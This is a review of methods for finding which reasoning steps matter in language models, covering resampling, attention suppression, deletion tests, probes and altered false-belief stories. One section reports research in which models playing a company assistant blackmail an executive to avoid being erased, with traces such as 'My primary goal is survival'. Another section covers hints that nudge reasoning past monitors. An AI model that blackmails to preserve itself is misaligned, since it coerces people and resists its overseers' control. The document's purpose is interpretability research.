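This solves the problem of repetition but introduces a selection effect. Suppose 98% of rollouts with s3 ("So Sally still thinks it is in the basket") answer "basket". After s3 is removed, 80 of 100 rollouts state the same conclusion later, and all 80 answer "basket". The other 20 never state it, and only 8 of them answer "basket". The divergence is 0.12 over all 100 rollouts and 1.68 over only those 20. But the conclusion may be missing from those 20 because the model had already reasoned its way to "box". Measuring only those 20 would then attribute to s3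 a difference that arose elsewhere.

### Do stated motives matter?

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from one by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model plays a company's AI assistant and reads emails revealing that an executive will erase it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their traces include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." For each of four reasoning models, the team took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

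Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all types of sentence, but on the stricter measure, sentences that plan the blackmail scored highest. Statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. They also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more likely to be rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

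The selection effect makes the high score for plans less convincing. A rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always state a plan for it somewhere, so keeping only rollouts without such a plan mostly removes the ones that end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is stronger evidence, because selection would tend to raise it. The labelling rules should have raised it too, since they counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation.

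However, this result is about sentences, and Macar and colleagues accept that their method cannot rule out a motive that the text does not express. After "My primary goal is survival" is removed, the prompt still includes emails announcing that the model will be erased, and it tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Testing whether the threat matters would require changing the prompt.

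### Why hand edits mislead

In the blackmail scenario, inserting a sentence by hand to test what a step does barely changed the outcome, though it takes much less compute than resampling. Macar and colleagues think the model treats foreign text as irrelevant or as something it did not write, and then ignores it or corrects course. They instead sample many candidate sentences from the model at the chosen point and select one with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan. For some targets, sentences selected this way eliminated blackmail.

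The team gave an AI agent access to the model's log-probabilities so that it could write more probable sentences to insert, but these still had less effect than sampled ones.

The pattern was different in mathematics. The table shows how often the text right after an inserted sentence ignored it or changed direction.

| Task | Source of the sentence | No effect | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
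| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On math problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. Their warning about hand edits therefore applies mainly to decision-making tasks, and tests that insert mistakes into calculations may be more reliable than the warning implies.

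### Hidden hints

Resampling can also show how a hint in the prompt affects reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave the main *Thought Anchors* model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then, for every possible cut in the trace, they kept the sentences before it, removed the hint from the prompt, and sampled 100 rollouts.

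The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the trace was retained, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hinted model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. A monitor that looks for a single false statement could easily miss this bias.

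All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, so some of the rise follows from selection, as it did when Bachmann and colleagues kept only correct traces. Traces that reached the same wrong answers without a hint would be a useful control. The curves' gradual rise is better evidence for nudging, because a single decisive sentence would have produced a jump.

Macar and colleagues sampled only one rollout from each sentence in a study of job applications, in which Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate. They used eight résumés with names that suggested different ethnicities and genders, and generated 500 traces for each résumé and name. They then grouped similar sentences from different traces and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" across each group. Averaging works here because many traces contain nearly the same sentences, so it would not help with a single unusual trace.

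The method can separate a sentence's influence from correlation. Traces that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. On one résumé, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate of interviews by 5.9 percentage points. On another, a reminder that the decision was only about an interview raised the rate by 7.5 points.

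Most of the listed effects are much smaller. With 2,000 sentences in a group, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points, so an effect of 1 or 2 points may be chance. Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified usually discouraged an interview. Chance could explain why "So maybe he's overqualified" is still among the five most encouraging sentences for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

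Ethnicity and gender never appeared as reasons in the traces, but sentences that favoured or discouraged an interview appeared at different rates for Black women and white men. In a separate regression, differences in the sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups, though this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The regression did not use resampling, so some of the sentences could have accompanied a decision the model was already going to make, as "Therefore, the answer is no" does.

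## How far the methods agree

Attribution methods often rank the same words or steps differently. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in a 2022 study of explanation methods for machine learning. The data scientists they interviewed often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction and had no principled way to choose between them. The dispute over attention weights began when Jain and Wallace similarly showed that attention disagreed with both gradients and removal.

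Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A sentence can have a small direct effect and a large total effect, so suppression and resampling should differ to some extent. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences like this rather than from error.

### Three methods on the same traces

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling, attention suppression and receiver heads to the same 20 traces. They compared the results using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank everything in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

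| Comparison | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |

The correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the two methods agree on which of two links is stronger about 57% of the time at a correlation of .20 and about 62% at .34, compared with 50% for guessing.

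Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different aspects of causality and the resampling scores are noisy. The higher value for nearby sentences supports the first reason, since direct and total effects should differ less when little text separates the sentences. Two methods can also agree about the strongest links and still have a low Spearman correlation. A trace of 144 sentences has about 10,000 pairs, and in most of them one sentence probably has almost no influence on the other, but the order of these pairs counts as much as the order of the important ones. In the case study of the number 66666, many of the sentences that stood out under suppression also received high attention from receiver heads.

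The scores could also correlate just because both methods give higher scores to nearby pairs of sentences than to distant ones. Limiting the comparison to pairs fewer than five sentences apart reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because influence can fall steeply over the first few sentences. The results therefore support the claim that suppression and resampling have something in common, but they are too weak to show that a high suppression score for a particular link predicts a high resampling score for it.

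Ferrao and colleagues found similar agreement in their multilingual study. ContextCite favoured the last reasoning step, and saliency, a gradient score for each token that they summed over each step, also rose towards the end of the reasoning. But the two analyses used different problems and prompts. ContextCite covered responses to 250 test questions per language, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The saliency analysis covered eight training questions in each of three languages, with no examples. The methods therefore agree only on a general trend, which any two methods that estimate direct effects would probably show.

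### How noise limits a correlation

Chance variation in the rollouts lowers the correlation between resampling and any other method. The standard formula is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_a × R_b)

R_a and R_b are the reliabilities of the two methods, meaning the share of the variation in each method's scores that reflects real differences rather than noise. Suppression involves no sampling, so running it again on the same trace gives the same scores, and its reliability is close to 1. The limit then depends only on the reliability of resampling. The formula is approximate for rankings.

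Suppose a later sentence appears in about 10% of rollouts, and the researcher has 100 rollouts with the earlier sentence and 50 without it. The standard error of the difference is about 0.05. If the true scores of different pairs also have a standard deviation of 0.05, about half of the variation in the measured scores is noise, which gives a reliability of 0.5. Two methods whose true scores agreed perfectly would correlate at .71, and an observed correlation of .20 would correspond to a true one of .28.

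A true correlation of .80 would require a reliability of about 0.06, meaning 94% of the variation in the resampling scores would be noise. Noise can therefore explain part of the low values, but only extreme noise could hide strong agreement.

A researcher can estimate the reliability of the scores by splitting the rollouts into two halves, calculating the scores from each half and correlating them. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of .40 between halves gives a reliability of .57, and correcting for this raises the .20 to .26. The split-half correlation of .67 in *Thought Anchors* is not a substitute, because it describes attention heads rather than the resampling scores of sentences.

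Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did measure the noise in a related score. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. The advantage is the probability that rollouts from just after the step reach the model's original answer, minus the same probability for rollouts from just before it. They separated steps by blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts at every boundary.

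Testing each step separately would produce many false alarms in a trace with hundreds of steps, and applying a standard correction would hide many real effects. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of the outcome stays constant between jumps, and use an algorithm to find the jumps. If the probability is flat for 20 steps, all 1,000 rollouts from those steps contribute to the estimate, and the standard error at a probability of 0.5 falls from 0.07 to 0.016. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that it changed the probability of the outcome by more than 0.1. Because it pools steps, the algorithm can miss a step whose effect the next step reverses.

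To find the noise ceiling, they ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and checked the ranking against labels from the other half. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one, because only about 2% of the steps were consequential. The ranking scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Even a ranking by the true advantage of every step could not score 1 against these labels, so the ceiling is a much fairer standard than 1 for judging other methods.

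### Deletion tests

Most comparisons between methods use a deletion test, which removes the text a method ranks highest and measures how far the target's probability falls. A better ranking should make the probability fall sooner.

To test AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues took each unit of the output and removed the highest-ranked earlier unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units. They plotted the drop in log-probability against the number of units removed and used the area under the curve as the score, so higher is better. Scores depend on the model and the length of the traces, so they are only comparable for the same model and dataset. The table compares AttriCoT with an adapted version of the suppression method from *Thought Anchors*.

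| Dataset | AttriCoT, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Suppression, same model | AttriCoT, Qwen3-8B | Suppression, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 216.7 | 181.8 | 166.6 | 161.3 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 256.1 | 221.3 | 147.6 | 134.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 264.4 | 228.2 | 139.6 | 127.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 203.0 | 176.0 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 347.6 | 335.3 | 291.7 | 292.4 |

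AttriCoT did better in nine of these ten comparisons. On ZebraLogic, the two methods were practically tied for all three models in the study; the standard error for Qwen3-8B is about 3. Deleting random pairs of units as well doubled the computation but raised AttriCoT's score on GSM8K with the 14B model only from 216.7 to 218.6.

The team also tried a method on GSM8K that needs less compute. It sets the attention to a unit to zero in a single transformer block and passes the result to the output through a small network. The method scored 87.4 for the 14B model, or 111.4 after they trained the network. The low score is unsurprising because information about a sentence can still reach later tokens through the other 47 blocks.

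They also asked language models to read the trace and rank the earlier units by importance. For the same model and dataset, these rankings scored between 95 and 154, so the best of them did better than the attention shortcut but worse than suppression. The comparison has no random ranking as a baseline, so it is hard to say how good any of these scores is in absolute terms.

### Testing removal by removal

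AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because its default scores are leave-one-out scores, which are computed by removal, the same operation the test uses. The first point on its curve is therefore the largest drop that any single removal can produce, which no other method can beat. Suppression measures the effect of blocking attention instead, so a test that blocked attention would probably favour it.

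The advantage is only certain for the first removal. In the earlier example of a repeated fact, removing x1 or s1 alone lowered the log-probability of "basket" by 0.05, and removing both lowered it by 2.20. Suppose that removing x2 ("Sally leaves the room") lowers it by 0.30 and that this effect simply adds to the others:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
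| x2, x1, s1 (ranked by single removals) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.50 |
| x1, s1, x2 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.50 |

A method that recognised x1 and s1 as a pair would score worse than leave-one-out after the first removal and clearly better after the second. A deletion test can therefore expose a weakness of leave-one-out scores if it removes enough text and another method ranks the repeated facts higher.

A high score in such a test shows that a method predicts the effect of deleting parts of the recorded text, which is useful for shortening a prompt. The score is weaker evidence about which steps shaped the reasoning, because a plan could cause twenty later sentences and still rank low if those sentences stay in the text when the plan is deleted.

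### When two tests reverse the order

One alternative is to check whether a method finds the evidence that people marked as relevant. Liang and colleagues used both kinds of test to compare DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B. Their deletion test masks the top-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measures the probability of the full recorded response after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so lower is better. DeltaTrace had the lowest score on 10 of 13 tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace was on mathematics problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349.

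The other three tasks ask the model to look up two, four or eight keys hidden in a long text. FlashTrace had the lowest score on these tasks, but DeltaTrace found more of the sentences that contained the answers. The table also includes the AttnLRP method and the HotpotQA dataset, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Task | Deletion score: DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Evidence found: DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP |
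|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 67% | 46% | 21% |
| Four keys | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.263 | 47% | 40% | 20% |
| Eight keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.377 | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.155 | 85% | 75% | 88% |

On HotpotQA, AttnLRP had the worst deletion score of the seven methods and the best result for finding evidence. It led the evidence test by only one question (42 of 48, or 88%, against 41, or 85%), but its result there is clearly not the worst. The deletion test ranks single tokens, while the evidence test adds up the positive scores in each sentence and checks whether all the supporting sentences are near the top. A method that gives high scores to the wrong words in the right sentences could therefore do badly on the deletion test and well on the evidence test.

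DeltaTrace's deletion results are also partly circular, because the test and the method both mask tokens with the end-of-text token and measure the same log-probability. The evidence test avoids this, but it assumes that the model used the evidence a person would use. If Qwen3-8B answered a HotpotQA question from memory, an accurate method would give the supporting passages low scores, and the test would count this as a failure.

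A method that uses the same kind of operation as the test doesn't always score well on it. On the longest variable-tracking chains, a simple perturbation method did worse than DeltaTrace (0.466 versus 0.140, where lower is better). This may be because the recorded response repeats the prompt's assignments, so changing one of them has little effect.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with relevance propagation (AttnLRP and CP-LRP) on 60 errors that Qwen3 models made in coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use. For each error, they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct result, and attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input. They then masked the top-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens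 on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient, which failed in 3.3% of cases.

In one case, the user asked for a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style with no commas, and the model wrote a comma. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both relevance methods put more weight on "not allowed" and "commas". The two relevance methods differed little. You et al. found CP-LRP closer to single-token removal in BERT, so which is better may depend on the model and the test.

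The masking test counts an error as fixed when the wrong token is no longer ranked first, regardless of which token replaces it. Damaging an essential part of the prompt could therefore have the same effect as removing the cause of the error. Tan and colleagues kept only the errors for which they could find a suitable alternative token, which were 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. All the scores are for input tokens, so the results may not apply to links between reasoning steps.

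### The smallest set of steps that is enough

Nikankin and colleagues tested rankings in the opposite way, by asking how few steps the model needs to reach the correct answer. They used mathematics problems that five reasoning models solved with reasoning but failed without it in at least four of five attempts. From each trace, they removed steps that state the answer directly and kept the shortest opening part that still led to the correct answer. The search then removed further steps, starting with the lowest-ranked, and undid a removal if the remaining steps failed either of two conditions:

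- Sufficiency: after reading only the remaining steps, the model must give the correct answer in at least four of five samples.
- Attainability: the remaining steps must still be fairly probable as a continuation of the prompt.

The second condition excludes sets that are sufficient only because they reveal the answer. Nikankin and colleagues measure it with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The score is 1 if the remaining steps have a perplexity no higher than the full trace, and 0 if their perplexity equals that of the correct answer given immediately. If the full trace had a perplexity of 2 and the immediate answer 12, a set with a perplexity of 4 would score 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

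They compared a ranking by gradient influence, a ranking by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and a random order. The table gives the average size of the final set as a percentage of the opening part, so a lower percentage is better.

| Dataset | Ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
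| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

The gradient ranking beat the random order in nine of ten cases, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. In the tenth, OLMo-3 on HARP, the random order was better by 2.2 points. The models could therefore work without most of the steps, but the gradient added little to what the search found by trial and error.

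The search itself may favour the random order. With only five samples, a set that leads to the correct answer 70% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing the sufficiency test. Each lucky pass makes the set smaller, and the random search has more chances to get one because it considers every step for removal, while the other two first choose a smaller group of influential steps. This could also contribute to Gemini's poor results, though its ranking was worse than the random order by 5 to 13 points in every case.

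There can also be more than one smallest set. If two steps both state that Sally put the marble in the basket, the search can remove either one, and the search order determines which is kept. The kept step then counts as important and its duplicate as removable, although the model may have used both. The steps in the set are enough for the answer, but they may differ from the steps the model relied on when it wrote the trace.

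### Language models as judges

Gemini ranked the steps poorly, so it is unclear whether anyone can identify important steps by reading a trace. Nikankin and colleagues also asked Gemini to classify single steps as removable or not, using equal numbers of each. Even with the full context, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Du and colleagues give an example that shows why the task is hard. While solving a geometry problem, a model twice generated a sentence suggesting that it had made a mistake. The two sentences look almost equally promising. After the first, the model pointed to the problem setup as the possible source and proposed checking again, which had no effect on the probability of its eventual answer. After the second, it pointed to the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

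They tested language models on traces from Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode. The judges rated the advantage of every step, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about nine times lower than the noise ceiling. The team then trained models of the same sizes to predict the probabilities from the text. The results depended on whether the trace ended in a correct answer:

| Traces | Trained models | Noise ceiling |
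|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | 0.28 to 0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

For incorrect traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better trained models rated in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. For correct traces, the share was only 8% to 16%, with a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues point out that some of the success on incorrect traces may come from a shortcut, because the step that states a wrong answer is often consequential and easy to recognise. Larger models did not do much better after training, which suggests that the text contains little usable information about which steps mattered in a correct solution, although better training data could still help.

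In the tests by Wei and colleagues, language models that read the trace did relatively better, perhaps because they had a different task, which was to rank the earlier text that a given sentence depends on. A reader can often see that a calculation uses a number from three lines above. But the trace doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer without a step, because that depends on what else the model might have written.

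### Probes of importance

Probes of a model's activations have been much more successful. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes that distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model had processed each step without the text before it. The activations come from before the model writes the later steps, so the probes cannot use those steps to judge importance. Probes trained on one model's activations could also predict another model's labels.

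The choice of labels weakens this result. A step was labelled removable if the gradient-based selection had discarded it at the start, and important if it remained at the end of the search. The steps in between, presumably the hardest to classify, received no label. The probe therefore partly predicts whether a step has a low gradient influence on later text, which is itself a property of the model's computation. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to control for this circularity.

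*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) uses labels from resampling instead, and reports that simple probes can predict them reliably with a tiny fraction of the compute. It argues that this success suggests the labels reflect real properties of the computation rather than artifacts of the measurement. That inference is only partly convincing, because a probe can also learn to predict an artifact. For example, noise in the divergence inflates the scores of calculations more than those of plans, and Bogdan and colleagues showed that a sentence's type can be predicted from activations. A probe that learned only the sentence type could therefore predict some of this inflation. The evidence would be stronger if the probe also worked among sentences of the same type and position.

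Scalena and colleagues addressed a related question, using probes to detect whether the model had settled on an answer. The probes identified the stage of the reasoning with high accuracy, including on types of task absent from the training data. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected the commitment boundary shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This test doesn't depend on the labels being right, but it only shows that the probe can detect when the model has written enough, not which steps led to the answer.

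### Why two methods disagree

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Du and colleagues point out that a necessary step has an advantage of zero if the model would reach the same answer anyway. Deleting or corrupting that step could still give a high score, and both results would be correct.

Even two scores from the same rollouts can measure different things. Suppose a step leaves the probability of "basket" at 0.6 but lowers "box" from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises "drawer" from 0.1 to 0.3. If the model's answer was "basket", the step's advantage is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.22. The divergence is better if the wrong answers matter, and the advantage is better for explaining why the model said "basket".

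This may be one reason why two resampling studies rank sentence types differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that plans and doubts had the largest effects and that self-checks had small ones. Du and colleagues also found that doubts were often consequential in correct responses. But calculations were among the most consequential steps when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, and self-checks were among them when it did not. The studies also used different models, divided the traces differently, and summarised each type differently (one by its average effect, the other by the share of steps above a threshold), any of which could have changed the order.

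How a method combines scores can matter more than which method is used. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, suppression scored 161.3 in the deletion test when Wei and colleagues averaged the divergences directly, and 98.5 when they took logarithms first. AttriCoT scored 166.6, so taking logarithms changed suppression's score by about twelve times the difference between AttriCoT and suppression with direct averaging.

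Noise is easier to identify because repeating the measurement with new rollouts changes the result. A disagreement that persists with many more rollouts must have another cause.

Disagreement between two methods is evidence of an error only if both are meant to estimate the same quantity. The single-block attention shortcut clearly meets this condition, because Wei and colleagues designed it as a less compute-intensive substitute for removing a unit and rerunning the model. Its score of 87.4 against 216.7 therefore means that it is a poor substitute. The gradient's result on the 60 errors is a similar case, because its scores were meant to show which input tokens kept the wrong token ranked first.

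Several causes of disagreement can act together. Suppose resampling shows that s2 ("Anne moved it to the box while Sally was away") makes s3 ("So Sally still thinks it is in the basket") far more likely, but the suppression score for the link between them is near zero. A researcher could first repeat the rollouts to see whether the large effect persists, then check the suppression scores of single words, since averaging may have hidden a strong effect on "still". Deleting s2 would show whether blocking attention missed an effect. If the words of s3, including "still", also remain likely after the deletion, the model can probably infer the content of s2 from the prompt. Even then, resampling could show a large effect, because the sentences that replace s2 may lead the model to write about something else.

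## Testing whether a step is grounded in the input

Step s3 ("So Sally still thinks it is in the basket") might not be grounded in the story, even if every attribution method indicates that it depends on s2. A model trained on many such stories could produce all three steps from a learned pattern, with each step making the next more likely. To find out whether the steps depend on the story, a researcher has to change the story and run the model again.

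### Support, cause and use

Three properties of a step are easy to confuse:

- Support: the story gives good reason to believe the step.
- Cause: the model wrote the step because of what the story says.
- Use: the answer depends on the step.

A grounded step has support and cause, and the fact that supports the step must also be the fact that led the model to write it. These made-up steps have only one property each:

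| Step | Property | Why it lacks the other two |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally did not see Anne move the marble." | Support | The model writes this about every story of this type, even when Sally stays, and would answer "basket" without it. |
| "Sally left because she was angry with Anne." | Cause | The model writes this only if Sally leaves, but the story never mentions anger, and the answer is the same without it. |
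| "People usually keep marbles in baskets." | Use | The story doesn't say this, and the model writes it about any marble, but the answer would be "box" if the sentence named boxes. |

A reader can check whether the story supports a step by comparing the two. To check whether the model uses the step, a researcher changes it and lets the model continue, as in resampling. To check whether the story caused the step, the researcher has to change the story.

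A step can also depend on one fact but not on another that it should depend on. If a model always names the container Sally put the marble in, replacing "basket" with "drawer" in x1 will change s3. But s3 should also depend on x2 ("Sally leaves the room"), because Sally's belief is out of date only if she missed the move. Changing x1 alone would not reveal that s3 does not depend on x2.

### Rewriting the story

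A good test needs two kinds of edit. Keyword edits change the names of the containers, their order or how often they appear, but not Sally's belief about the marble's location. State edits change what Sally knows, even if only a few words differ. The table covers six versions of the story. For each version, it gives the correct answer, which a model that tracks states would also give, and the answers that three keyword rules would produce.

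| Version of the story | Correct answer | First container mentioned | Container mentioned most often | Container after "Sally puts the marble in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| A drawer and a jar replace the basket and the box | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Opens with "A box and a basket stand in the room." | basket | box | box | basket |
| Ends with "The box is red." | basket | basket | box | basket |
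| x2 becomes "Sally watches Anne." | box | basket | basket | basket |
| x2 and x3 change places | box | basket | basket | basket |

(If two containers appear equally often, the most-mentioned rule picks the one that comes first.)

The rule in the last column passes every keyword edit but fails when Sally sees the move, so a researcher who used only keyword edits would mistake it for belief tracking. State edits alone could also mislead, because a model might answer "box" whenever the word "watches" appears. A version in which Sally leaves the room and watches a bird would reveal that rule. Swapping x2 and x3 would also reveal it, because the swap changes only the order of the words.

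*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes ready-made pairs of this kind, with 945 items on whether a character should believe or doubt something, given what they have seen. Changing one word or a short scenario reverses the correct continuation. Most items in its social-reasoning sets are a single sentence and a question, so they are better suited to testing one inference than a long trace.

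For each version of the story, the researcher samples many rollouts and counts which container the model names, both in the step about Sally's belief and in the answer. The effect of the state edit on the answer is

effect = P(box | Sally watches) − P(box | Sally leaves)

If 95 of 100 rollouts end in "box" when Sally watches and 5 of 100 do when she leaves, the effect is 0.90. The same calculation for the keyword edits should give a value near zero. Counting how often the rollouts name each container is safer than comparing whole sentences with an embedding model, which could miss a change of container.

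The sampling temperature matters too. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some variation between rollouts. Many studies of false-belief stories use a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most likely token. A single answer at that setting could stay "basket" even if the edit raised the probability of "box" from 0.05 to 0.40.

Checking each step separately can show where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose that when Sally watches, the model writes "Anne moved it to the box while Sally watched. So Sally still thinks it is in the basket." Then s2 has changed with the story, but s3 has not. The model included the new fact in its reasoning but did not use it to infer Sally's belief.

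If the answer changes, it is still unclear whether the model used the trace to reach it. A researcher can test this by pairing the original story with the trace the model wrote for the new story, and the new story with the original trace. If the answer follows the trace, the model used the trace, and if it follows the story, the model took the information directly from the prompt. However, both pairings contain a contradiction, which may make the model behave in a way it never would with its own trace.

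### What each method would give for two models

A model that tracks states and a keyword follower that always names the container after "Sally puts the marble in" would both write the same s1, s2, s3 and answer for the original story. The table shows the expected results from each family of methods.

| Method | State tracker | Keyword follower |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from s2 to x2 | High | High, because the model still reads "leaves" to write "away" |
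| Gradient or relevance of x2 for "basket" minus "box" in s3 | Positive, unless s2 already supplies the fact or the function is flat | Near zero |
| Path products from the answer to x2 | High, through s2 | Possibly just as high |
| Deleting x2 from the prompt with the trace fixed | Small effect, because s2 repeats the fact | Small effect |
| Forcing an answer after each step | "Basket" throughout, if the model can track beliefs without writing | "Basket" throughout |
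| Resampling s2 | Near zero if the prompt is enough, higher if the model needs to write the fact down | Near zero |
| Rewriting x2 and rerunning | s3 and the answer change to "box" | s3 and the answer stay "basket" |

Attention scores fit both models, whether high or low, because they don't show what the heads retrieved or what the model did with it.

Gradients and relevance scores are more likely to distinguish the two models, provided the target is the difference between "basket" and "box". A clearly positive score for "leaves" would be evidence against the keyword rule. A score near zero would fit both models, since the tracker may use "away" in s2 instead. The log-probability of the whole sentence would be a worse target, because "still" might depend on s2 in both models.

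Path products of sentence scores have the same problem. In the keyword follower, s2 may affect only the word "still", but x2 would get credit for the answer anyway.

Deleting both x2 and s2 would avoid the repetition. The tracker might then switch to "box", while the keyword follower would not. But it would be unclear from the remaining text whether Sally saw the move, so even a good tracker could reasonably keep "basket". Replacing x2 with "Sally watches Anne" removes this ambiguity.

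A high resampling score for s2 shows that the continuation depends on s2, which would be evidence of use, but not evidence that the model wrote s2 because of x2. The two models would respond differently to another story, so methods that never change the facts often cannot distinguish them.

### False-belief stories with small changes

Researchers have rewritten false-belief stories since 2023, mostly to test whether models understand beliefs at all. Michal Kosinski had reported that language models solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In one of Ullman's alterations, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside.

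Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, used such alterations to build a dataset of 1,088 questions, with up to ten altered versions of each basic story. They also recorded what the main character believes after every sentence. In one story, Esther finds a closed paper bag of sweets labeled "vegetables". Her belief about the contents is "unknown" until she reads the label, and "vegetables" after that. For the marble story, the sequence would be basket, basket, basket, or basket, basket, box if Sally watches.

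Six open models had to state the character's belief after each sentence and then answer. A chain counted as correct if it matched an annotated sequence of beliefs in order and ended in the same belief, though it could skip repeated beliefs. This directly checks whether the input supports the chain. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions for some of the changes.

| Change to the story | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
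|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Unrelated information added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| A known trickster describes the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character can see into the container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| A preposition changes, such as "in" to "on" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The character has to infer the contents from what others know or feel | 37.6% | 25.5% |

The models did fairly well with added distractions, which resemble a keyword edit, but much worse when a small change let the character see the object. For example, if the mangos are on the box instead of in it, a label on the box no longer misleads anyone. A model guessing at random would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 24.2% suggests that the models often gave the answer to the familiar story, as a model following keywords would.

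These averages are rough because each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions per kind of change. For Llama 3 with transparent containers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 79%. The tests also included no model newer than 2024. Nickel and colleagues could not control the format of traces from models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, so they left those models out. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that such models handle altered stories better.

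Nickel and colleagues also wanted to know whether the answers depend on the chains. They calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no measurements, for whether the chain is correct and whether the answer is correct. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 across the six models. Four models scored at least 0.4, the researchers' threshold for calling a model faithful. The researchers concluded that the models mostly follow the reasoning they write.

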